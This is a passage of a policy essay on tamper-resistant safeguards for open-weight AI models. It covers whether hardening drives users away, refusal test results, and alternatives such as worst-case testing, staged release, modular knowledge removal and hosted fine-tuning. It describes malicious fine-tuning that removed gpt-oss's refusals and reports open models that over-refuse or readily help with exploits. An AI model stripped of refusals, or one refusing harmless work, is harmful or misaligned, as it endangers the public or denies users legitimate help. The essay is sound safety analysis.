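Download totals are less reliable. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives Alibaba more than 3 billion downloads in six months, or about 500 million a month. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, when a new version came out. Their count leaves out several kinds of model, which may explain much of the difference. Either way, Qwen is far ahead of Google, which had 418 million downloads in 2026 by mid-August, and Meta, which had 227 million.

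Fine-tuners who want an American or European model can choose from many, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and NVIDIA's Nemotron. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4 are also available, but they are too new for their download counts to be very informative.

Permissive licences, small model sizes and low prices probably attract people to the Chinese models. According to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. Qwen comes in many small sizes, which need less powerful hardware, and about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Price matters to people who pay a company to run the model. 凤凰网 lists GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which GLM-5.2 beat in a web design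 test, at $50.

A fine-tuner who is unhappy with a tamper-resistant model can find a substitute in an afternoon, though switching to it will take longer.

### How well protected are the alternatives?

The popular alternatives vary a lot in how often they refuse dangerous requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, with mixed safeguards that allowed it to help develop cyber exploits, for example. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish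 the test.

Other open models do much better. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested three of them alongside Claude, and three of the four models refused 96% to 99% of the prompts in a standard collection of harmful requests. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.6 over five tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9. Models from the same company can also differ widely. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests of older models by the firm Holistic AI, in which one Qwen model resisted 84% of attempts to trick it with clever prompts and another resisted only 32%.

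These tests used unmodified models, so they don't show how long the refusals would survive fine-tuning. Someone who switches from a hardened model to Nemotron loses tamper resistance but keeps good refusals, at least until they first fine-tune it. Someone who switches to GLM-5.2 may lose both tamper resistance and good refusals.

At least one team, the security analysts in AvePoint's account, switched to GLM-5.2 because of other models' refusals. This is a clear case of legitimate users leaving because of a restriction, but the restriction was refusals rather than tamper resistance. The team wanted a model that would do the job without modification, and it might never have tried to fine-tune the others.

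### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known user backlash against a filtered open model came in November 2022, when Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after removing sexual images from the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to choose between blocking images of children and blocking pornography.

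Many users were angry. Creative Bloq quotes one who wrote that the company had "nerfed the model" and another who said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". The second complaint is about false positives, like the medical papers that the *Deep Ignorance* filter discarded. It is plausible because the image filter was very strict. The threshold was 0.1, so the filter could remove an image that a detector scored as only about 10% likely to be unsafe.

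Besides the filter, version 2.0 had a new text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Users could no longer get pictures in the style of particular artists. According to The Decoder, Stability AI had not removed those artists from the training data, though some users suspected it had. Mostaque attributed the loss to the way the new version encoded data. Anyone who went back to version 1 to imitate a favourite painter therefore left because of the encoder, not the safeguard.

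Stability AI then relaxed the filter. *Stable Diffusion v1 vs v2*, an unofficial guide, reports that version 2.1 was trained for 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98, which removes only images that the detector flags with near certainty. This looks like a response to the complaints, and if so, their clearest documented effect was that the developer loosened its filter.

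It is much harder to tell whether many users left. The complaints came from people who cared enough to post, and there seems to be no good before-and-after count of downloads or derivatives. The two versions also had different strengths, so a count alone would not isolate the filter's effect.

The case also differs from tamper resistance because version 2 was still easy to train. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune the missing sexual content back in, and Microsoft offered a tool for fine-tuning version 2.1 on 5 to 10 images of a subject. A tamper-resistant version would have removed that remedy, probably giving dissatisfied users a stronger reason to leave.

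The filter also did not affect copies of version 1 that people already had. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which Mostaque said he wanted to prevent.

### Strict models that did well and badly

Some users complained that OpenAI's gpt-oss refused too many harmless requests, but it was still extremely popular. Lambert and Brand measure popularity with a score that allows for a model's size and age:

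score = the model's downloads t days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A model that scores 1 is level with the tenth most popular in its class. The larger gpt-oss model scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. If its refusals had driven away people who tried it, we might expect the score to have fallen.

CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. A related Kimi K2 model resisted only 42% of attempts to trick it in Holistic AI's tests, so weaker safeguards evidently don't guarantee that a model will attract users. Kimi K2 Thinking is also far larger than gpt-oss and needs much more expensive hardware, but even on Lambert and Brand's score, which compares it with other very large models, it only stayed around 1.

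MiniMax's models could support the opposite conclusion. M2 resisted every attempt in Holistic AI's tests, and the score of the next version, M2.1, which was in the same size class as gpt-oss, fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days. With so few models to compare, someone could pick a pair to support either view.

We also can't tell from the gpt-oss figures how popular the model would have been with fewer refusals. OpenAI's name must have attracted many users. Some users who disliked the refusals may have switched to copies with the refusals removed, whose downloads Hugging Face counts separately. And because ordinary methods can remove the refusals, users had less reason to leave gpt-oss than they might have to leave a tamper-resistant model.

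### Testing whether hardening is the cause

Comparing a model family's usage before and after a safeguard is added could easily mislead. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of open-model traffic going to Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Meta released Llama 4 in April without a tamper-resistant safeguard. If it had included one, many people would now cite the drop as proof that such safeguards drive users away.

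A better study would compare a hardened model with a similar one that stayed unhardened over the same period. Alibaba, for instance, could harden one size of a new Qwen model and leave the neighbouring sizes alone. If H is the number of new derivatives of the hardened size each week and C is the number for a neighbouring size, the estimated effect is

(H after − H before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose H falls from 1,000 to 700 while C falls from 1,000 to 900. The estimated loss is 200 derivatives a week. But if 50 of the people who left the hardened model moved to the neighbouring size, C would otherwise have fallen to 850, and the real loss is 150. The comparison model therefore has to be similar enough to follow the same trends, but not such a good substitute that people who leave the hardened model switch to it. A researcher would probably want several comparison models, some from other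 developers.

This design still would not show why people left. A TAR-like model is worse at general tasks and may also be harder to train, and either could put fine-tuners off. A small randomised trial could separate the two causes by giving volunteers one of three models under neutral names: the original, the hardened version, or an unhardened model that is as weak as the hardened one on general benchmarks. The volunteers would fine-tune the model on their own data and then decide whether to keep it. If they abandoned the hardened model more often than the equally weak one, difficulty in training would be the likely reason. Telling half of the volunteers about the safeguard would show whether its reputation also affects their decision.

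Surveys are easier, but the existing ones were not designed to answer this question. Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open models with those still using them. Those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems, but the two groups named cost and compliance at similar rates. In Western Europe and Israel, 22% of developers complained of difficulty with fine-tuning, compared with 11% in East Asia outside Greater China, but the list of possible complaints did not include refusals or safeguards. Even if it had, a user whose training run failed because of a hidden safeguard might have reported a fine-tuning problem or blamed the hosting software.

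Price changes with known dates could give a rough idea of how readily people switch models. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August. Usage data from the following weeks should show how many customers left, though people who run DeepSeek's models on their own machines would have had no reason to leave.

### What developers stand to lose

If users do leave, the safeguard protects fewer people. Suppose a hardened model would have prevented 1,000 small businesses from accidentally weakening their chatbots' refusals, but 300 of them switch to another model. Only 700 then benefit, and the effect on the other 300 depends on what they switch to. Those who choose an ordinary open model are roughly where they would have been without the hardening, and those who choose a closed service gain whatever filters its provider runs. Those who choose a copy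 with its refusals stripped out are worse off than if the model had never been hardened.

The developer would also learn within days, from falling downloads, that hardening loses customers. It would have little evidence of what the safeguard had achieved, because an attack that someone gives up on leaves no record. Even a well-intentioned developer with a growth target could easily conclude that the safeguard had been a mistake. Stability AI's change of threshold suggests that this could happen quickly.

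Most developers earn little directly from open models. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Their developers benefit in other ways, as when Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud business and NVIDIA uses Nemotron to show what its chips can do. Companies that sell computing power have a particular reason to dislike a safeguard that stops people from training, because some of their customers buy that power to train models.

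If hardening drove away the fine-tuners who make a model's popular derivatives, the developer could also lose many users who never fine-tune anything. Rai describes a cycle in which more developers adopt a model family, build more versions of it and so attract new users.

A developer that hardens its models when its rivals don't risks losing users to them. If one country required hardening by law, its developers would face much the same risk from foreign rivals. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. An American rule would mostly affect models that fewer OpenRouter users had chosen.

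Some commercial pressure favors protected models. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, second only to the cost of computing. A bank or health service might prefer a base model whose refusals survive its own fine-tuning, if the model was otherwise just as good. That could help a safeguard like CRL, which barely affects general ability, but the same bank would be very unlikely to accept the loss of ability that TAR causes.

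### Would most users notice?

One objection is that a narrow safeguard would affect too few people to change which models the market favors. Many companies never fine-tune, and a safeguard like the weaker *Deep Ignorance* filter hardly affects general ability. If Alibaba released a Qwen model that lacked only some dangerous virology, a legal department using it would probably never notice, and the virologists who would notice are a small group.

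I find this convincing for a well-made data filter, but much less so for safeguards that reduce general ability. Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best open model by default. Even users who wouldn't notice a 12-point loss on MMLU in their own work could see the model's lower position on a public leaderboard. For methods like SEAM and CTRAP, whether users leave depends on how often harmless data triggers the trap, which nobody has measured well.

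A safeguard can get a bad reputation even if it affects hardly anyone. Users of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suspected deliberate restriction when the new encoder no longer recognised their favourite artists' names, and a developer that announces a tamper-resistant safeguard should expect some users to blame it whenever a training run fails. The developer could answer some of these complaints by publishing side-by-side training results for the hardened and original models. Not announcing the safeguard would avoid the early complaints, but fine-tuners who triggered it would have no way of knowing what had gone wrong.

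## Can developers avoid the cost or move it elsewhere?

A developer that expects to lose users by hardening a model could leave the public weights easy to train and address the danger another way. It could check whether the model is dangerous enough to need hardening, release it gradually, limit the most sensitive knowledge to vetted users, or keep the weights private and let customers fine-tune on its servers. Some of these options place almost no burden on legitimate fine-tuners, while others exclude some of them altogether.

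### Measuring the worst case before release

OpenAI took this route with gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do after someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore used what they call malicious fine-tuning to attack gpt-oss before its release. They assumed an attacker with strong engineering skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch, so the study estimates the danger from well-funded, top-tier attackers.

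They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two domains. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

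OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model.

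In cybersecurity, gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, and neither model could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The extra training made little difference, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

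OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. These results contributed to its decision to publish the weights without tamper-resistant training.

This was close to ideal for legitimate fine-tuners, who got a model that trains normally while OpenAI paid for the study. Even the virology group probably lost little. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this lowered the model's biology scores.

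The estimate could still be too low, because the researchers had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try training the model on the documents that the filter had removed. But they also didn't fine-tune the rival open models for harm, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them.

### What happens when the model is too capable

Measuring a model's risk lets developers avoid hardening it only if the result is reassuring, and reassuring results were already becoming less likely when gpt-oss came out. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If that gap held, open models as capable as ChatGPT Agent would have appeared by summer 2026.

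AI's cybersecurity abilities have advanced even faster. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. A developer with an open model as capable at this could not rely on the argument OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

A developer could still argue that its model is no more dangerous than those people can already download. Thinking Machines made roughly this argument for its Inkling models in July 2026. After its own tests, a worst-case fine-tuning study and tests by four outside organisations, it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

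That standard gets easier to meet as other developers release more dangerous models. If everyone accepts new models that score up to three points above the best open one on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases could raise the best open score by 30 points, even though none raised it by more than three. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider the total risk. They think even small open models may eventually reach High, and that safe releases will then probably need new methods. Their examples include hardening methods such as TAR and self-destructing models, so measurement may only postpone the drawbacks of hardening.

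### Opening a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer offers limited access first and publishes the weights later. The early stages might include a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. Casper and colleagues explain that staging the release lets the developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public. Thinking Machines' rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

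Thinking Machines has staged the release of some models but not others. It published the weights of the first Inkling on the day it announced the model. At the same time, it previewed a smaller version but held back the weights for testing (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). It released those weights 15 days later (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026).

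The next generation had a clearer hosted-only stage. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could use and fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's online service, while its weights stayed closed. The company planned to publish them the following week, once outside testers had finished. Until then, customers could not download the models they had trained.

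A wait of a week or two is a small burden for fine-tuners. The legal department could spend it preparing its contracts, and a customer who was happy to use Tinker could start at once. The wait also costs Thinking Machines little, because the company already runs a fine-tuning service. The hosted stage would be an expense for a developer without one. Fortune (2026) reports that Tinker is Thinking Machines' source of revenue and that the company is not trying to make money from Inkling itself. Any developer with a fine-tuning service has a commercial reason to make the hosted stage last longer than safety requires.

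It is less clear how much protection a short stage provides. In a week, outside testers might find a reason to cancel the release, but they could also do that before anyone else gets access. A week is far too short for software maintainers to fix most of the flaws a strong model might find, and attackers can wait for the release. Better evidence for staging would be a case where a developer saw something worrying during the hosted stage and changed its plans. Longer stages would help defenders more, but Thinking Machines points out that models improve so quickly that lessons from a slow release could be out of date.

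Nobody can reverse the last stage. Someone unconnected with Thinking Machines already hosts a mirror of the first model, also called *Inkling*, on Hugging Face and adds no restrictions to the model's permissive licence. If the company withdrew its own copy, this one would still be available.

### Giving vetted researchers a fuller version

A developer can also make two versions of a model, with the sensitive knowledge missing from the public one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a broader scheme with three levels of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models anonymously, while users of more capable ones would have to register. Only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use models near the frontier, and the provider would log their activity and could end their access. This is only a proposal, but researchers already have to apply for the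 WMDP biology papers, a small-scale version of the same idea.

The obvious way to make two versions is to train one model on filtered data and another on all the data, which roughly doubles the cost of training. Several teams have tried to get both versions from a single model by storing the sensitive knowledge in parts that the developer can remove.

Most of this work builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so documents on a chosen subject mainly update a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part then removes much of what the model learned about the subject.

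In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and tested it on a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a tiny part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only that part. Most other articles could update the whole network, but the model had to process some of them with the reserved part switched off. Once the reserved part had started to specialise, it also absorbed much of the biology in unlabelled documents.

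People who work near a blocked subject, such as medical researchers, might lose less with a removable part than with a strict filter. A strict filter that also removed material on medicine, chemistry and environmental science made the model noticeably worse at those subjects. The model that Shilov and colleagues trained with a removable part did better at them than the strictly filtered one, even though it was worse at biology.

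*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, which adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. One of the models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models. A vaccine institute could get virology without cybersecurity, and a security firm could get the reverse.

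GRAM also worked better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the data. On the removed subjects, the filtered models still did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM.

Both methods require training a new model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, offer one for existing models, called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token:

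1. REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, adds copies of them to the model, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model further. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and ordinary text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off.
3. It trains the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep ordinary text away from them.
4. It removes the copies and uses a light dose of the unlearning method RMU to clear out some of what remains.

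On a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, removing the copies lowered the hazardous biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, the REX model's hazardous score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

That comparison probably makes the public model look more durable than it is. In the REX procedure, the developer reattaches the copies before this further training and removes them again afterwards, so that the copies can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise spread through the model. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies, so their own fine-tuning, harmless or not, could restore more of that knowledge than these figures suggest.

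*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the ordinary and restricted abilities in one published file. A secret key, which lists how to rearrange about 5% of the weights, unlocks the restricted abilities. Without it, the model behaves normally but lacks them. In one test, a small model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. A vetted hospital with the key could use the restricted abilities on its own machines, which it could not do with a closed service.

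| Method | Models tested | Measured cost | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues' method | Up to 254 million parameters | About 5–6% more computing for the same general ability | 350 steps to regain biology, the same as strict filtering; 50 for RMU |
| GRAM | Up to 5 billion | No extra training computing; up to 10% more active parameters in part of each layer | About the same as filtering in a short test |
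| REX | Includes a 35-billion-parameter Qwen | Under 3 points of MMLU on Qwen, plus the extra training | Good with the copies attached during training |
| Secret key | 180 and 650 million | About 5% more computing in the main training | Resists fine-tuning, by its developers' account |

These burdens are small compared with the 12.6 points that TAR's biosecurity version lost, and most of them fall on the developer. But only REX has results on a model of a size that many people use, and tests of the other methods mostly used harmless stand-ins such as Spanish, ordinary biology or invented facts. Where subjects overlap too heavily to separate, as Roland and colleagues caution, vetting would have to cover many people in ordinary medicine as well as a few virologists.

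### The more people it trusts, the more likely a leak

A fuller version helps researchers only if they can get it, and each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. If n institutions each have an independent chance p of leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this is about 18% for 20 institutions and 87% for 200. A leaked key would be especially awkward because it is much smaller than a set of weights and would unlock every copy of the public model already downloaded. The developer could use a new key for its next model but could not change the old one.

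Developers therefore have a good reason to be selective, and institutions are easier to check than individuals. A large vaccine institute has a security office and a legal department that can sign a contract. A retired virologist, a doctoral student between posts or an independent safety researcher may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove. The MAIAM proposal reserves its top level for organisations, so it would exclude these individuals from that level. Researchers in poorer countries could have similar trouble if the developer doesn't recognise their institution.

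Most other fine-tuners don't need the missing knowledge and could simply use the public version.

### Fine-tuning only on the developer's servers

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends training data to a service, which trains the model and runs the result. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how Tinker lets developers do this with a few lines of Python, while the company manages the processors and saves the results. Hosting works as a safeguard only while the weights are unavailable. It doesn't stop misuse of the open models Tinker offers, such as Qwen, because an attacker can download them and train them elsewhere.

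It can be much easier than training a model in-house, and quite cheap. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, lists a training price of $1.50 per million tokens for shorter documents. At that price, one training pass through 5,000 contracts of 5,000 tokens each would cost the legal department about $38. Running the finished model would cost extra.

The legal department would have to send the contracts to another company. The provider needs access to the text to train on it, and a provider that wants to catch misuse has a reason to inspect the text and keep records. An agreement can limit what the provider does with the data, but the department has to trust the provider to comply and to keep intruders out. Some firms in sensitive industries accept this arrangement. Fortune names the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates as a Tinker customer. A hospital with strict rules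 on patient records, or a law firm whose clients forbid outside processing, may not have that choice.

Customers also give up control. The provider can raise its prices, retire the model, or suspend an account because an automated check wrongly flags a toxicology dataset as dangerous. Customers can't compress the model to run on a laptop or merge it with another one, and they can use only the training methods that the service supports. Some research also requires direct access to the weights, as Orgad and colleagues' work on pruning did. A provider could offer tools for such research, but it would have to anticipate what researchers need.

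In return, the provider can check who its customers are and keeps the other controls of a closed model. It cannot rely on screening the training data, however. In work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*) found that checks on individual training examples have basic limits when each example can look harmless by itself. Monitoring how people use the finished model is probably more valuable, but this stops working once they can download it.

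### Which fine-tuners can use each option?

| Fine-tuner | Tested, then released | Hosted first, weights later | Restricted public version, fuller one for vetted users | Hosted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal department with confidential contracts | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Yes, with the public version | No |
| Virology group at a recognised institute | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Yes, once approved | If the provider accepts its data |
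| Virologist with no institution | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Probably not | If the provider accepts the person and the data |
| Safety researcher who edits weights | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Yes, unless the work needs the removed knowledge | Rarely |
| Small-language broadcaster | Yes | Yes, after a wait | Yes, with the public version | If it is willing to share its recordings |
| Hobbyist with a home computer | Yes, if the model fits | Yes, after a wait | Yes, with the public version | Only while paying for the service |

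Testing a model and then releasing it is clearly the best option for fine-tuners, so a developer has little reason to harden a model that passes an honest worst-case test. For a more dangerous model, removing the sensitive knowledge from the public version looks better than only hosting the model, as long as the danger lies in specialised knowledge. Removal lets the legal department keep its contracts in-house, and it burdens only people who need the removed knowledge. It would help much less with a model whose danger comes from strong general programming ability, because removing that ability would ruin the model for ordinary users.

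A developer could also combine vetting with hosting. Institutes with good security could receive the weights of the fuller version, while individuals who pass a lighter check could fine-tune that version on the developer's servers. These individuals could still misuse the model, but they couldn't leak its weights. This would give the retired virologist access. It would not help an independent clinician who needs the removed knowledge but is forbidden to send patient records to an outside company.

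## When is it worth designing for sophisticated attackers?

A developer that decides to harden a model and publish all of it still has to choose which attackers to defend against. It can aim low, to stop novices and prevent accidents, or aim higher, to stop practitioners and, if possible, funded teams. The higher target protects the public better if it works, but it will probably burden legitimate fine-tuners more.

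### The case for a high target

A few capable attackers could do more harm than many incompetent ones, so a safeguard that stops 99% of would-be attackers may prevent much less than 99% of the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

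Release is also permanent. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined attacker can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can't make anyone update those copies either. A safeguard therefore has to withstand every attack that people invent later, and an attack that needs a research team today may be available as a free script in two years. A developer who wants to keep novices out in 2028 may need to plan for practitioners now.

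Open models are also becoming capable enough for this to matter. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were cheaper too. One long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

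Open models may be more than "only months behind" in the most dangerous skills. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. A later test suggests that this caution was justified. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models.

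Skilled attackers often need an AI model least, which also qualifies the claim that they cause most of the severe harm. A state weapons programme, for example, has its own virologists. In its safety policy, Google DeepMind expects "low to medium resourced actors" to gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

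But a novice in biology who is a good programmer might gain a lot from a model's knowledge of viruses and also be able to remove an ordinary safeguard in an afternoon. Such people are a better reason to set a high target than the state programme is, because a safeguard that stops competent practitioners could keep them from getting that help.

### The case for a low target

The main argument for designing only against less sophisticated attackers is that safeguards aimed at more sophisticated ones have not worked. If a safeguard meant to stop experts fails to stop them, it burdens legitimate fine-tuners without protecting anyone. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar view of current methods. It cites the same several-hundred-step limit in outsiders' tests and adds that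 unlearning sacrifices some good uses of whatever it removes.

Hardening a model may burden everyone who fine-tunes it, though only a tiny share of them would ever have misused it. The burden is also fairly certain, but we can only guess how much harm hardening prevents. Casper and colleagues, who want more research on safeguards for open models, acknowledge that it is unclear how much risk open models add to what closed ones already pose.

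Most users never tamper with a model, but that is a weaker argument, because tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to stop the users who do.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States abandoned open models, riskier Chinese ones would spread further. The same reasoning could count against a safeguard that makes an American model unpleasant to use. But Hedlin also calls for American developers to find ways to remove dangerous abilities and to build protections that people cannot easily strip out.

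Hedlin also proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would give developers a reason to harden their models even if they lost users by doing so. It would not help the legal department whose model learns contracts badly, unless the performance standard also tested how well models learn from harmless fine-tuning.

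Chinese policy could change how many unprotected alternatives are available. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and that the government has not decided how to balance them. If China required stronger safeguards on its open models, both attackers and legitimate fine-tuners would have fewer unprotected models to choose from.

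### Where the policy documents stand

Özcan and colleagues take the strictest position. They want developers to open a model only as far as it has been shown to be safe, and not to release it at all if they can't do so safely. They also describe TAR and similar safeguards as promising but early-stage. These views imply that a developer with a very dangerous model should keep it closed for now rather than trust a safeguard designed for sophisticated attackers. They think open access may remain appropriate for most models.

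The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues say developers should test open models for risks, including those that fine-tuning could create, before releasing them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for research on tamper-resistant unlearning. They also call for work on society's ability to cope with misuse, because they think prevention alone is not reliable once the weights are public.

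None of these documents sets a target tier, and developers rarely set one either. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 leading AI developers in April 2026 and found that eight described some kind of attacker, many in terms as vague as "low-skilled" or "terrorists". The other four, Cohere, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI, described none. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed whom they are worried about. The coding company Magic gave the most specific description: an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate.

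Zhang suggests describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A biosecurity safeguard, for example, might be designed to stop one person who can train models but has no biology degree, with $10,000 and a few weeks. Giving testers the same resources would make "resistant to practitioners" a testable claim.

### A rule for raising the target

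A simple rule is to raise the target if the added harm prevented exceeds the added cost to legitimate users. The harm prevented is

H × s × u

H is the expected harm from people whom the low target would not stop, s is the share of that harm caused by people whom the high target would stop, and u is the share of those people who cannot get the same help elsewhere. We include u because a safeguard prevents no harm if the attacker switches to another model that is just as useful.

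*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a way to estimate H. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm expected without AI.

The following example uses invented figures throughout. A unit of cost or harm is worth $100, and a model has 10,000 legitimate fine-tuners. A low-target safeguard costs each of them 1 unit, for a total of 10,000. With a high-target safeguard, 80% stay and lose 10 units each, and 20% leave and lose 5 units each in switching:

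(8,000 × 10) + (2,000 × 5) = 90,000

Raising the target therefore adds 80,000 units of cost. Those who stay presumably have no replacement that would cost them less than 10 units.

Now suppose attackers would make 20 attempts over the model's life, each with a 1% chance of causing 2 million units of harm, so H is 400,000. If the high target stops half of these attempts, and the attacker has no substitute in half of the stopped attempts, it prevents 100,000 units of harm, which is more than the added cost. If the attacker has no substitute in only a fifth of them, it prevents 40,000, which is less than the added cost, and the developer should keep the low target.

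The answer changes when u falls below 40%. Other plausible changes can reverse it too:

| Invented case | Added cost | Harm prevented | Raise the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those stopped have no substitute | 80,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| A fifth have no substitute | 80,000 | 40,000 | No |
| Half have no substitute, but the safeguard stops only 35% of the harm | 80,000 | 70,000 | No |
| Half have no substitute, but a million other users also lose 0.1 units each | 180,000 | 100,000 | No |

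The last case represents a safeguard like TAR, which makes the model worse for people who never fine-tune it. A loss worth $10 to each of them outweighs everything else in the example.

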